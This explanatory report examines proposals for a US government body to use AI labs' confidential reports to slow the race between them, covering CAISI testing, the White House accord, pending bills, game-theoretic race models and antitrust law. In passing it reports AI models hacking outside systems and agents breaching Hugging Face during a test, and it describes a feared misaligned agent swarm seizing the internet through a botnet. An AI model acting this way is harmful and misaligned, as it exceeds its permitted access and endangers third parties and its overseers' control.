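# Government-brokered coordination among domestic AI labs using confidential reports

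## What governments learn from AI labs and what they could do with it

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The best-known in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They compete for customers, investors and staff, and each knows only roughly how far the others have progressed. The federal government can learn more. Most of these companies already let officials examine some of their models before release, and bills now in Congress would require them to give the government much other information.

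Government-brokered coordination is a proposal for a government body, the broker, to use domestic AI labs' confidential reports to arrange common conduct among the labs. In these reports, a lab gives its government information on capabilities, training, safety tests or incidents that it does not give to rivals or the public. Supporters hope that a broker could slow the race between domestic labs. Critics fear that it would turn several competing firms into a single national competitor that races harder against other states.

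Racing here means giving up safety work or testing time to stay ahead. Suppose two labs each have a model that needs eight more weeks of tests. Each would accept the delay if the other did too. But neither knows the other's schedule, and a lab that waits while its rival ships may lose customers and its lead, so both cut the tests short. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this from carelessness. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report from September 29, 2026, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The report is consistent with racing, but it does not by itself show that the executives acted out of fear of a rival.

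### What the US government receives

President Biden created the first federal reporting duty for AI companies in October 2023 through *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Companies had to report very large training runs and share the results of their safety tests with the government. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, those results included whether users could trick a model into bypassing its built-in safeguards ("jailbreaking"). Biden made the duty compulsory under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that gives the president powers over industry. Republicans and the industry considered this use of the act an overreach. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office, according to a legal note on Mondaq. No compulsory federal duty has replaced it.

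The government now gets its information from AI labs by agreement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, tests frontier models. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date to August 2024, and it has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on May 5, 2026. The labs give CAISI their models, frequently with safeguards reduced or removed so that examiners can see what the models can do without them. By May 5, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

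Signing one of these agreements is voluntary. Officials outside CAISI also see what labs share, since evaluators from across government may take part and an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce, gives regular feedback. NIST says one purpose is to give government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition", which is a different aim from slowing anyone down. CAISI is also small, with an operating budget that Axios put at $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, says CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out the administration's AI action plan.

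On June 2, 2026, Trump opened a separate channel by signing the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It set up a voluntary scheme for examining models before release, for cybersecurity and national security purposes. A developer works with officials to settle whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", and can then give government evaluators access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. In return, the order requires protections for confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reads the order as giving central oversight roles to the National Security Agency and the Treasury. In August, Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won't publicly release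 AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and that only a select group of companies would know the details.

In practice, officials' dealings with the labs have also been only loosely "voluntary". Axios reported that Amazon flagged a jailbreaking weakness in an Anthropic model in mid-2026, and that export controls on Anthropic eventually followed. Anthropic and OpenAI both got the government's go-ahead before widely releasing their most powerful models, but the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision. A lab can decline to take part, but after that episode doing so would be risky.

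State rules are compulsory but require narrower reports. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. According to a summary by Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie, it requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Developers send the incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, along with confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of their models. The statute exempts both from public-records requests, but the office must publish an anonymised annual account of the incidents starting in 2027. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

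No single body sees every lab's position today, so the fully informed broker is still only a proposal. CAISI comes closest, with five companies, but neither round of announced agreements included Meta. Examining a nearly finished model shows what that model can do, but not how much computing power the lab has ordered for the next one, how much of the lab's research its own models now carry out, or how many weeks of testing the lab dropped to meet a launch date. NIST's account of the agreements mentions none of these. California learns about incidents, and the agencies in the June scheme learn about the models that companies choose to bring them. An official would have to combine all these channels to learn who is ahead and by how much, and would still have to guess who is cutting corners.

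### What a broker could do with the reports

If one office did receive all of this information, the least it could do is monitor the labs without telling them anything about each other. Officials would know when a dangerous capability was close and could prepare defences, or stop a particular lab if the law gave them that power. But a lab that hurries because it overestimates its rivals would keep hurrying. CAISI's current work is close to this minimum. Its evaluations lead to voluntary improvements in a lab's own products, and NIST does not describe giving labs any overview of the field.

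The office could instead return a summary that names no one, telling every lab, for example, that nobody is within six months of some capability or that the leader is only slightly ahead. A lab that feared being overtaken may then relax and finish its tests, but one that thought it was hopelessly behind may learn that it isn't and speed up. Leaving out the names also gives limited anonymity when there are only five or six labs, because each can subtract its own report from the total and make a fair guess at the rest.

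Alternatively, the office could set rules for the labs that depend on what their reports show. It might forbid any lab to start a training run above a certain size until every model at the current level has passed a given test. It might require the leading lab to spend an extra month on safety work whenever its lead exceeds three months. The labs would not need to see each other's reports, only to trust the office to read them correctly and treat every lab alike. But this approach demands much more of the government, which must have the authority to set the rules and a way to punish labs that break them. A false report would also lead to a wrong order, rather than only misinforming an official.

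### Testing together, pacing and pooling

The actions the labs would take together matter as much as how the broker uses what it knows, and people who favour "coordination" often mean quite different things by it.

In shared testing, labs submit their models to the same examiners, or agree on the same tests and exchange what they learn about hazards. Each lab still decides how fast to build and what to sell. Two companies can use the same test of what their models know about biological weapons and still compete fiercely, although testing takes time and may delay a release.

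A pacing agreement limits how fast labs increase capabilities, without necessarily halting development. It might cap the computing power used in a training run, set a minimum time between releases, or limit how much AI research AI systems may do without people. Because labs compete on how fast they increase capabilities, antitrust law, the law against agreements and conduct that restrain competition, is a much larger obstacle to pacing than to shared testing.

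Pooling means that labs combine their chips, researchers, data or trained models, or even merge. Labs that have pooled everything have no reason to race each other. But the combined project also has more resources than any of the labs had alone, so it may well move faster.

A single arrangement can combine these kinds of coordination. A common test also limits the pace of development if no lab may proceed until its model passes, and companies that begin by sharing safety research could end up sharing chips. Still, an argument about one kind may not apply to another. The concern that pooling resources would produce a faster national competitor is not an objection to shared testing. Nor would a record of labs sharing tests in good faith show that they would keep a pacing agreement, where the temptation to cheat is far greater.

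### The White House accord

The closest thing American labs have to a common arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI). Trump signed it on September 29, 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. First, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models do not break into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that those controls work. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too. Fourth, an independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish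 standards.

The reports therefore go no further than the companies' boards. Nothing in Mascellino's account requires an auditor to inform the government or a company to tell its rivals how far it has got, and there is no limit on the pace of development. The accord creates no legal requirement. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that it was only "a start", according to Basu. Its signatories also differ from the companies that have testing agreements with CAISI. Microsoft has an agreement but did not sign the accord, while Meta signed but has no announced agreement. The regular meetings may carry a legal risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination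 to "pace" AI development.

On December 3, members of the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met the signatories to settle some deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies are to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place and complete a first board-committee review by January 31, 2027. These deadlines are for the companies' own controls, not for reports to the government.

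### Bills before Congress

Congress has passed no law requiring AI labs to report to the federal government. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (December 4, 2026) found no clear consensus on which core ideas could make it into final legislation. Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) counts three serious bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for the evaluation of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

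The SAFE AI Act comes nearest to creating a broker. It is a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and is the only one of the three proposals with a Republican backer, Maloy. (Senator Mark Warner has a separate proposal under the same name.) The draft would put government evaluators inside the labs to test models before internal or external deployment. CAISI could also require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development, and to maintain a set level of human oversight. The government could therefore control the pace of development by order, without an agreement among the labs. Hashim and colleagues see delay as the draft's biggest problem, because most measures would wait 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency halting powers almost at once.

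Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees that day. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). These developers would have to report incidents and submit to independent audits. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, or its use inside the lab, after finding an "imminent catastrophic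 risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill to preserve stricter state laws and to add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte has not endorsed the changes.

Two other bills would affect what the government learns. The AI Kill Switch Act, which is in the House Homeland Security Committee, would require incident reports to the Homeland Security Department within 15 days and let the department order a slowdown or shutdown. Incidents during structured testing do not count, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). That is an odd gap, because the July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill's introduction, began in such a test. An older bill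 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make testing by the Energy Department compulsory before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on their AI bill.

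Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January. The next Congress will be friendlier to such bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Trump, who has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry, will still be able to veto them.

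## The case that a government broker can slow the race between labs

Supporters of a broker believe that labs race largely because each fears what the others will do. If so, a government that knows what every lab is doing could remove much of that fear and slow the race. Researchers' formal models of such races mostly leave governments out, but they show what a broker would have to change.

### What competition does to safety

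In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't work as intended, it causes a disaster that harms every team equally.

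For example, a team with a capability of 1.5 that chooses a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.6. A rival with a capability of 1.2 can beat it by lowering its safety level to 0.5, for a score of 0.7. If it does, the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

Teams skip more safety precautions the more they mind a rival succeeding. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Teams also skip more precautions when doing so helps them more. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some ceiling, and the higher the ceiling, the more capability matters compared with skipping precautions.

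Armstrong and colleagues work out the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. Setting enmity at 1 and the ceiling at 2 in their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

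More teams usually mean more danger, because more rivals might win by taking a risk. The exception is when capability matters far more than cutting corners on safety and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team seldom beats a large field. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. A broker could provide some of the same benefit without a merger. If every lab must reach the same safety level before it proceeds, no lab can win by falling below that level, however many labs there are.

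### What labs should know about each other

The table also shows that learning a rival's capability can make disaster more likely. If two teams have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.7 and each knows only its own, the stronger team is fairly confident of winning and chooses a safety level of 0.95, so the chance of disaster is 5 percent. If the teams learn each other's capabilities, the stronger one sees how close its rival is and cuts its safety level to 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 80 percent.

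For two teams with capabilities of 1.2 and 0.2, the effect is the opposite. The stronger team would choose 0.6 if it knew only its own capability, but once it learns that its rival is far behind, it can take every precaution. At high enmity, the damage from close races outweighs this benefit, so on average it is safer for teams not to know each other's capabilities. At low enmity, and where skill counts for little, openness can be safer.

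Confidential reports that only officials read let the government learn which labs are close to each other without giving the labs information that would make them race harder. This is a reason to send the reports to a government and not to rivals. The reports don't reduce the risk by themselves. With two teams, secrecy keeps the modeled chance of disaster at 33 percent instead of 42, and officials would have to act on what they learned to lower it further. With five teams, secrecy makes almost no difference at these settings, but it matters again if skill counts for more (33 percent with secrecy and 45 without, at a ceiling of 4).

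Real labs also already know a lot about each other. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If every lab knows that, much of the harm that Armstrong and colleagues attribute to openness may have happened already. Secrecy would mainly hide what labs don't yet know about each other, such as how good their rivals' unreleased models are.

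*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model and reaches a different conclusion about information. It studies two states instead of several labs. The state with the better score is only more likely to win, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much more likely. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and a 65 percent chance when it is 6. With infinite decisiveness, the leader always wins, as in the earlier model.

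Armstrong and colleagues found that openness was more dangerous than secrecy whenever enmity was highest. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this holds only in highly decisive races. In their plotted case, with enmity at 0.9, openness is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. When decisiveness is low, luck plays a large part and skipping precautions gains a state little even against a close rival, so two states that know they are evenly matched have less reason to skip them. A state that can't see its rival and suspects that it is behind is slower to stop taking risks.

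The missile race of the 1950s is one of their examples of harm from ignorance. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, and the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind. By the time the Americans discovered the mistake in 1961, they had built 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had four. A trusted outsider who had seen both programmes could have calmed the American side considerably.

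Whether a broker should tell labs where they stand therefore depends partly on how decisive the AI race is, which nobody has measured. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Successive frontier models fit that description fairly well, and high decisiveness favours confidentiality. If a broker told labs where they stood only when they were far apart, they would soon learn to interpret its silence as a sign that the race was close.

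### To hold or to race

A broker may be more useful for helping labs trust each other than for managing what they know about each other's strength. In the earlier example, two labs have models that each need eight more weeks of tests, and each lab can hold its model back or race ahead. The table gives the value of each outcome to a lab, in arbitrary units, for two pairs of labs.

| | Both hold | It races alone | It holds alone | Both race |
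|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fearful labs | 6 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Tempted labs | 5 | 6 | 0 | 2 |

Fearful labs race only to protect themselves. A fearful lab does best by matching its rival, since it gets 6 instead of 5 by holding when the rival holds, and 2 instead of 0 by racing when the rival races. If the rival holds with probability *p*, holding is worth 6*p* on average, and racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2. The two are equal when *p* is two-thirds, so a fearful lab holds if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will.

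Credible assurance is therefore enough for fearful labs, and it doesn't need to be perfect. Say that a lab thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival will hold. A broker then reads the rival's confidential reports and confirms that it is holding. Even if the broker is so easy to fool that it would wrongly clear half of all racing labs, its confirmation raises the probability to two-thirds. (Out of 100 such rivals, it would clear all 50 that hold and 25 that race.)

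Tempted labs are much harder to slow. A tempted lab gets 6 instead of 5 by racing if its rival holds, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Racing is better for it in both cases, so no amount of assurance will make it hold. The broker needs an expected penalty of at least 1, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that a racing lab incurs it. If officials catch only a quarter of the labs that race, the penalty must be at least 4. When the expected penalty is exactly 1, a lab is willing to hold only if it is certain that its rival will. At 1.5 it needs to be only half sure, and at 2 its beliefs about its rival no longer matter.

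It is hard to tell whether the AI labs are fearful or tempted. Their leaders often say they would slow down if the others did. Fearful labs would say this, but so would tempted ones, since each of them does better when its rival holds back.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, suggest that whether firms race or pace together depends on how dangerous the race is. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady rate. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. If that risk is low, the firms race, and firms that start level cannot pace together permanently in equilibrium. If it is high, perpetual racing is not an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does. At intermediate levels of risk,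 racing and pacing are both equilibria, and both firms prefer pacing.

One of their examples falls in this middle range. By their formulas, two evenly matched firms would each earn 0.40 by pacing together and 0.345 by racing (in multiples of their starting rate of profit). A firm with a small lead would earn 0.340 if it slowed down while its rival kept racing. Firms like these would earn much more by pacing together than by racing, but slightly less by slowing down alone, so they can get stuck in a race that neither wants. A broker that persuaded both to slow down at once would not have to force them to continue.

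Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide new models until they deploy them. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds. At some intermediate levels of risk, pacing survives only if the period of hiding is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh take this as an argument for transparency about what firms have built internally.

This is compatible with the finding that secrecy is safer, because the two models deal with different situations. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* have no agreement, and they can use knowledge of a rival's strength only to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms hold back because each would find out if the other stopped doing so. A broker could tell labs whether anyone had broken an agreement without telling them how strong each rival was, which is probably the best argument for sending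 the reports to a government. This arrangement works best when the limit is the same for everyone, such as a cap on computing power, because confirming that a lab has stayed below the cap reveals little else about it.

### Private advice from a mediator

Game theorists call someone who advises the players in this way a mediator. Robert Aumann showed in 1974 that players can sometimes do better with a mediator who gives each of them private advice, even if they are free to ignore it.

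One of his examples can be applied to two labs that are each deciding whether to start a risky training run now or wait. If both wait, each gets a payoff of 6. If only one starts, it gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both start, the combined danger leaves each with 0. The mediator picks one of three plans with equal probability: both wait, only the first lab starts, or only the second starts. It tells each lab only its own part of the plan.

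A lab that is told to start knows that the other is waiting, so it obeys. A lab that is told to wait can't tell whether its rival is waiting too. The chances are even, so waiting is worth 4 on average (half of 6 plus half of 2) and starting is worth 3.5 (half of 7 plus half of 0), and the lab waits. Each lab gets 5 on average, compared with about 4.7 in the equilibrium where each decides independently at random. The advice has to be private, because a lab that knew its rival was waiting would start its own run and get 7 instead of 6.

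In the 1980s Roger Myerson extended the theory to players with private information, who report to the mediator before it advises them. A broker with confidential reports would do much the same. Such mediation works only if every player finds it worthwhile to report honestly and then follow the advice. Tempted labs would ignore advice to hold, because racing is better for them whatever their rival does. To restrain them, the government would need the power to punish, which would make it more of a regulator than a mediator.

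### How much a common rule could achieve

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much racing speeds up development. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs decides how much of its computing power to use for making models more capable. A lab that speeds up improves its chance of winning the commercial prize but bears only part of the danger it adds. Slower development is safer in the baseline case because safety researchers learn something every month, and what they learn makes all later models safer.

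In Gan's model, the three labs take 18 months when they race. A common rule chosen for their joint benefit would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. These figures are illustrative. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusts the model until its labs race at that speed. No adjustment works if the racing period is shorter than about 13 months.

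Gan's comparisons between policies are more useful to someone designing a broker. When only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, so the industry gets only part of the benefit. Safety requirements without a speed limit also achieve relatively little. If every lab had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, instead of the 5 percent Gan assumes, the chance of catastrophe would still be about 54 percent. Gan therefore expects the White House accord, which requires audits but sets no limit on pace, to leave the race as fast as before.

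Gan finds one way to slow the labs without any rule. If every lab published its research findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the coordinated pace. Publishing findings goes much further than telling rivals how capable a model is, because it gives them the means to match it. Labs abroad would get those means too. Gan also notes that in practice labs publish late and leave a lot out.

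### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

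The signatories did not ask any lab to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that those he had spoken to wanted the option of slowing down later, with support from a third party. Experts told Nolan, broadly in line with the models, that no company can credibly slow down by itself, so the labs want someone neutral to verify a slowdown and hold all of them to the same rules at the same time.

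In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that it might be good to start with domestic regulation and pursue an international agreement later. The group argued that the US government could already require companies to pace themselves, with little setup time. A reader replied on the group's blog that no law allows this. Officials have delayed individual labs. Nolan recounts that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of another. But those interventions affected access to finished models, not the speed at which labs build the next ones.

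### Amodei's September plan

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on September 12, set out a more definite plan and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors ("recursive self-improvement"). The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face, though they did little damage, had shown what a misaligned swarm could do. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

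Amodei thought that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He now believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The first of his three steps is for labs to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside examiners with employee-like access, and he committed Anthropic to this at once. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments.

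The second step is coordination between labs in democratic countries, on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Holland & Knight explain that the labs could agree on capability checkpoints. If a model could break into software without help at a certain success rate, for example, its developer would have to obtain particular alignment certifications before developing or deploying it further. The labs could also limit the ingredients of progress: the computing power they use for training, the structure of their training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei concedes that labs might find ways around limits on inputs, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*

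Press accounts often describe this step as a request for an antitrust waiver. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, for example, says that Amodei asked for a waiver so that labs could discuss joint limits on pace. But Amodei wrote more broadly that some forms of coordination would need government support, and a footnote quoted by Holland & Knight gives the options as "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". A waiver would let the labs negotiate among themselves, while mediation would put an official between them as a broker. Later in the essay, he says that regulation would be the most effective method because it would also cover labs that refuse to cooperate (quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*).

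Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that labs should pace the frontier and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the whole plan.

Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, telling Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. He argued that they had a duopoly at the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He added that they would face enormous liability if their products enabled a serious cyberattack, so being careful was good business.

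Sacks has a point, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model a leader that faces a high enough risk gains by slowing down alone, so labs that believe their own warnings may not need much persuasion. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face breach without waiting for its rivals. But a pause of a few weeks sets a lab back far less than the year or two that Amodei wants, and a lab that waited that long by itself could expect others to overtake it. The "duopoly" also looks doubtful. In November, Google said that its Gemini 4 Neon model ranked first on an independent index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker. Sacks suggested that the two companies could agree not to build superintelligence, but such an agreement between competitors raises the antitrust problem.

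### Talks without a broker

The labs seem unsure how much they need the government. After Amodei's essay, it emerged that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already discussing cooperation on safety, including an industry standards body. Business Today reported that Anthropic had proposed a limited waiver to let companies coordinate on safety, but Chris Lehane of OpenAI said the three could work together without one. Altman reportedly told employees that the companies would have to create the standards body without relying on the US government to lead.

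This may be realistic, given that Trump was calling fears about AI a "hoax" at the time. Companies can write common safety standards without a broker if each still decides how fast to build. But with a limit on pace, every lab would need to know that the others were keeping to it, and competitors would be poor judges of that. An industry body could hire independent inspectors, but it could not compel Meta or xAI to let them in.

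In November, OpenAI published figures on how the perplexity of its models in pretraining had improved over time, asked other labs to do the same, and proposed the measure as a tool for pacing, according to thezvi in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Public figures would let any lab see whether a rival had sped up, which the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need to know. They would also show each lab how close its rivals were, which could lead it to cut more corners in a highly decisive race. If labs sent the figures only to a broker, it could check them against an agreed limit without revealing the ranking.

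### A speed limit in law

By the end of November, Amodei was asking for a law built on five principles, set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The law would require risk assessments, outside tests and audits, and evaluators stationed inside each lab. It would also keep AI systems from building their successors without human involvement, and slow the advance of the frontier. According to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), labs would have to assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, not only before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and the government could block training as well as release if the risk was unacceptable.

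The speed limit is the most concrete part. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using it to work on future models, with an exception for safety research. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei wants Congress to require every lab to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let a qualified agency extend the period. Even if training took no time, a lab could use one model to help build the next at most 26 times a year with a 14-day wait, six times with a 60-day wait, and four times with a 90-day wait.

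Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this delay "very substantial" in a race where labs are so close together. It shows that a lab can slow down alone, but that it thinks it can spare little time. He proposes a legal waiting period that is longer than this delay and applies to all labs.

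A law like this would solve the problem of labs being tempted to race, because the government could punish those that did. Like the SAFE AI Act, it would make an agreement between the labs unnecessary. But the government would still depend on what the labs told it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports the call for risk assessments but doubts that anyone could write the requirement so that an unwilling lab couldn't game it. The waiting period has a similar weakness, because to enforce it officials would have to know when each lab finished training a model and how the lab used it afterwards, and outsiders can't see most of this.

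## What competition law allows and the safe harbors proposed

Unless Congress passes a law like the one Amodei wants, labs can slow down together only by agreement, and American courts are suspicious of agreements between competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would outlaw most business deals, so the Supreme Court applies it only to unreasonable restraints.

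Section 1 covers only agreements. A lab that decides on its own to delay a model doesn't violate it, even if rivals then do the same, because courts don't accept parallel behaviour alone as proof of an agreement. OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start assisting it if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Keeping this promise could violate Section 1. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that OpenAI could stop competing by itself, but the other project would presumably have to consent to the help. The two companies might then have an illegal agreement to limit output.

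Courts judge agreements in two main ways. Under the per se rule, they condemn some kinds outright, mainly agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the harms to competition against the benefits. The plaintiff must first show harm to competition. The companies must then show a benefit, and the plaintiff can still win by proving that they could have achieved it with less harm.

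The Justice Department can bring criminal or civil antitrust cases, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil ones. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue. Private plaintiffs bring most antitrust suits and can recover three times their losses. Some have already sued the labs over alleged coordination on pace. A safe harbor removes or limits antitrust liability for defined conduct that meets stated conditions. Its value to a lab depends largely on how many of these potential plaintiffs it stops.

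### From sharing data to slowing down

Sharing threat data carries the least antitrust risk. A lab that finds fake accounts copying its model can send the account details to its rivals without revealing anything about prices, customers or plans. Even so, labs are wary. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. He said its members had been cautious even in discussing how to identify distillation, the training of a new model on another model's outputs, and because of antitrust concerns had not discussed how to counter it.

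Testing a rival's models is slightly riskier, because the tester learns what the rival has built. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety evaluations on the other's public models. Tests of unreleased models would be more useful, but they could reveal what a rival will sell next and perhaps when. Companies that know this can compete less hard without agreeing to. Felstead still thinks courts would probably uphold most joint testing under the rule of reason. Labs that send their models to CAISI avoid much of the problem, as long as CAISI doesn't share what it learns about one lab with another.

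Agreeing on release conditions is even riskier, because labs that promise not to release any model that fails a common test are agreeing on when products reach customers. If they only write the test together and each decides what to do with the results, they are setting a technical standard, which courts usually judge under the rule of reason.

Just Security gives two examples of agreements that could help the public but that a court might see as restrictions on output. Labs might agree to offer new models only to trusted partners at first, so that Chinese labs wait longer for something to copy. They might also agree to give government evaluators more than the 30 days in Trump's June order, so that no lab loses ground by allowing extra time. If only the largest labs could afford to meet a condition, smaller companies could claim that its purpose was to shut them out.

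An agreement to slow development is the riskiest of all.

### Would a court condemn a pacing agreement outright?

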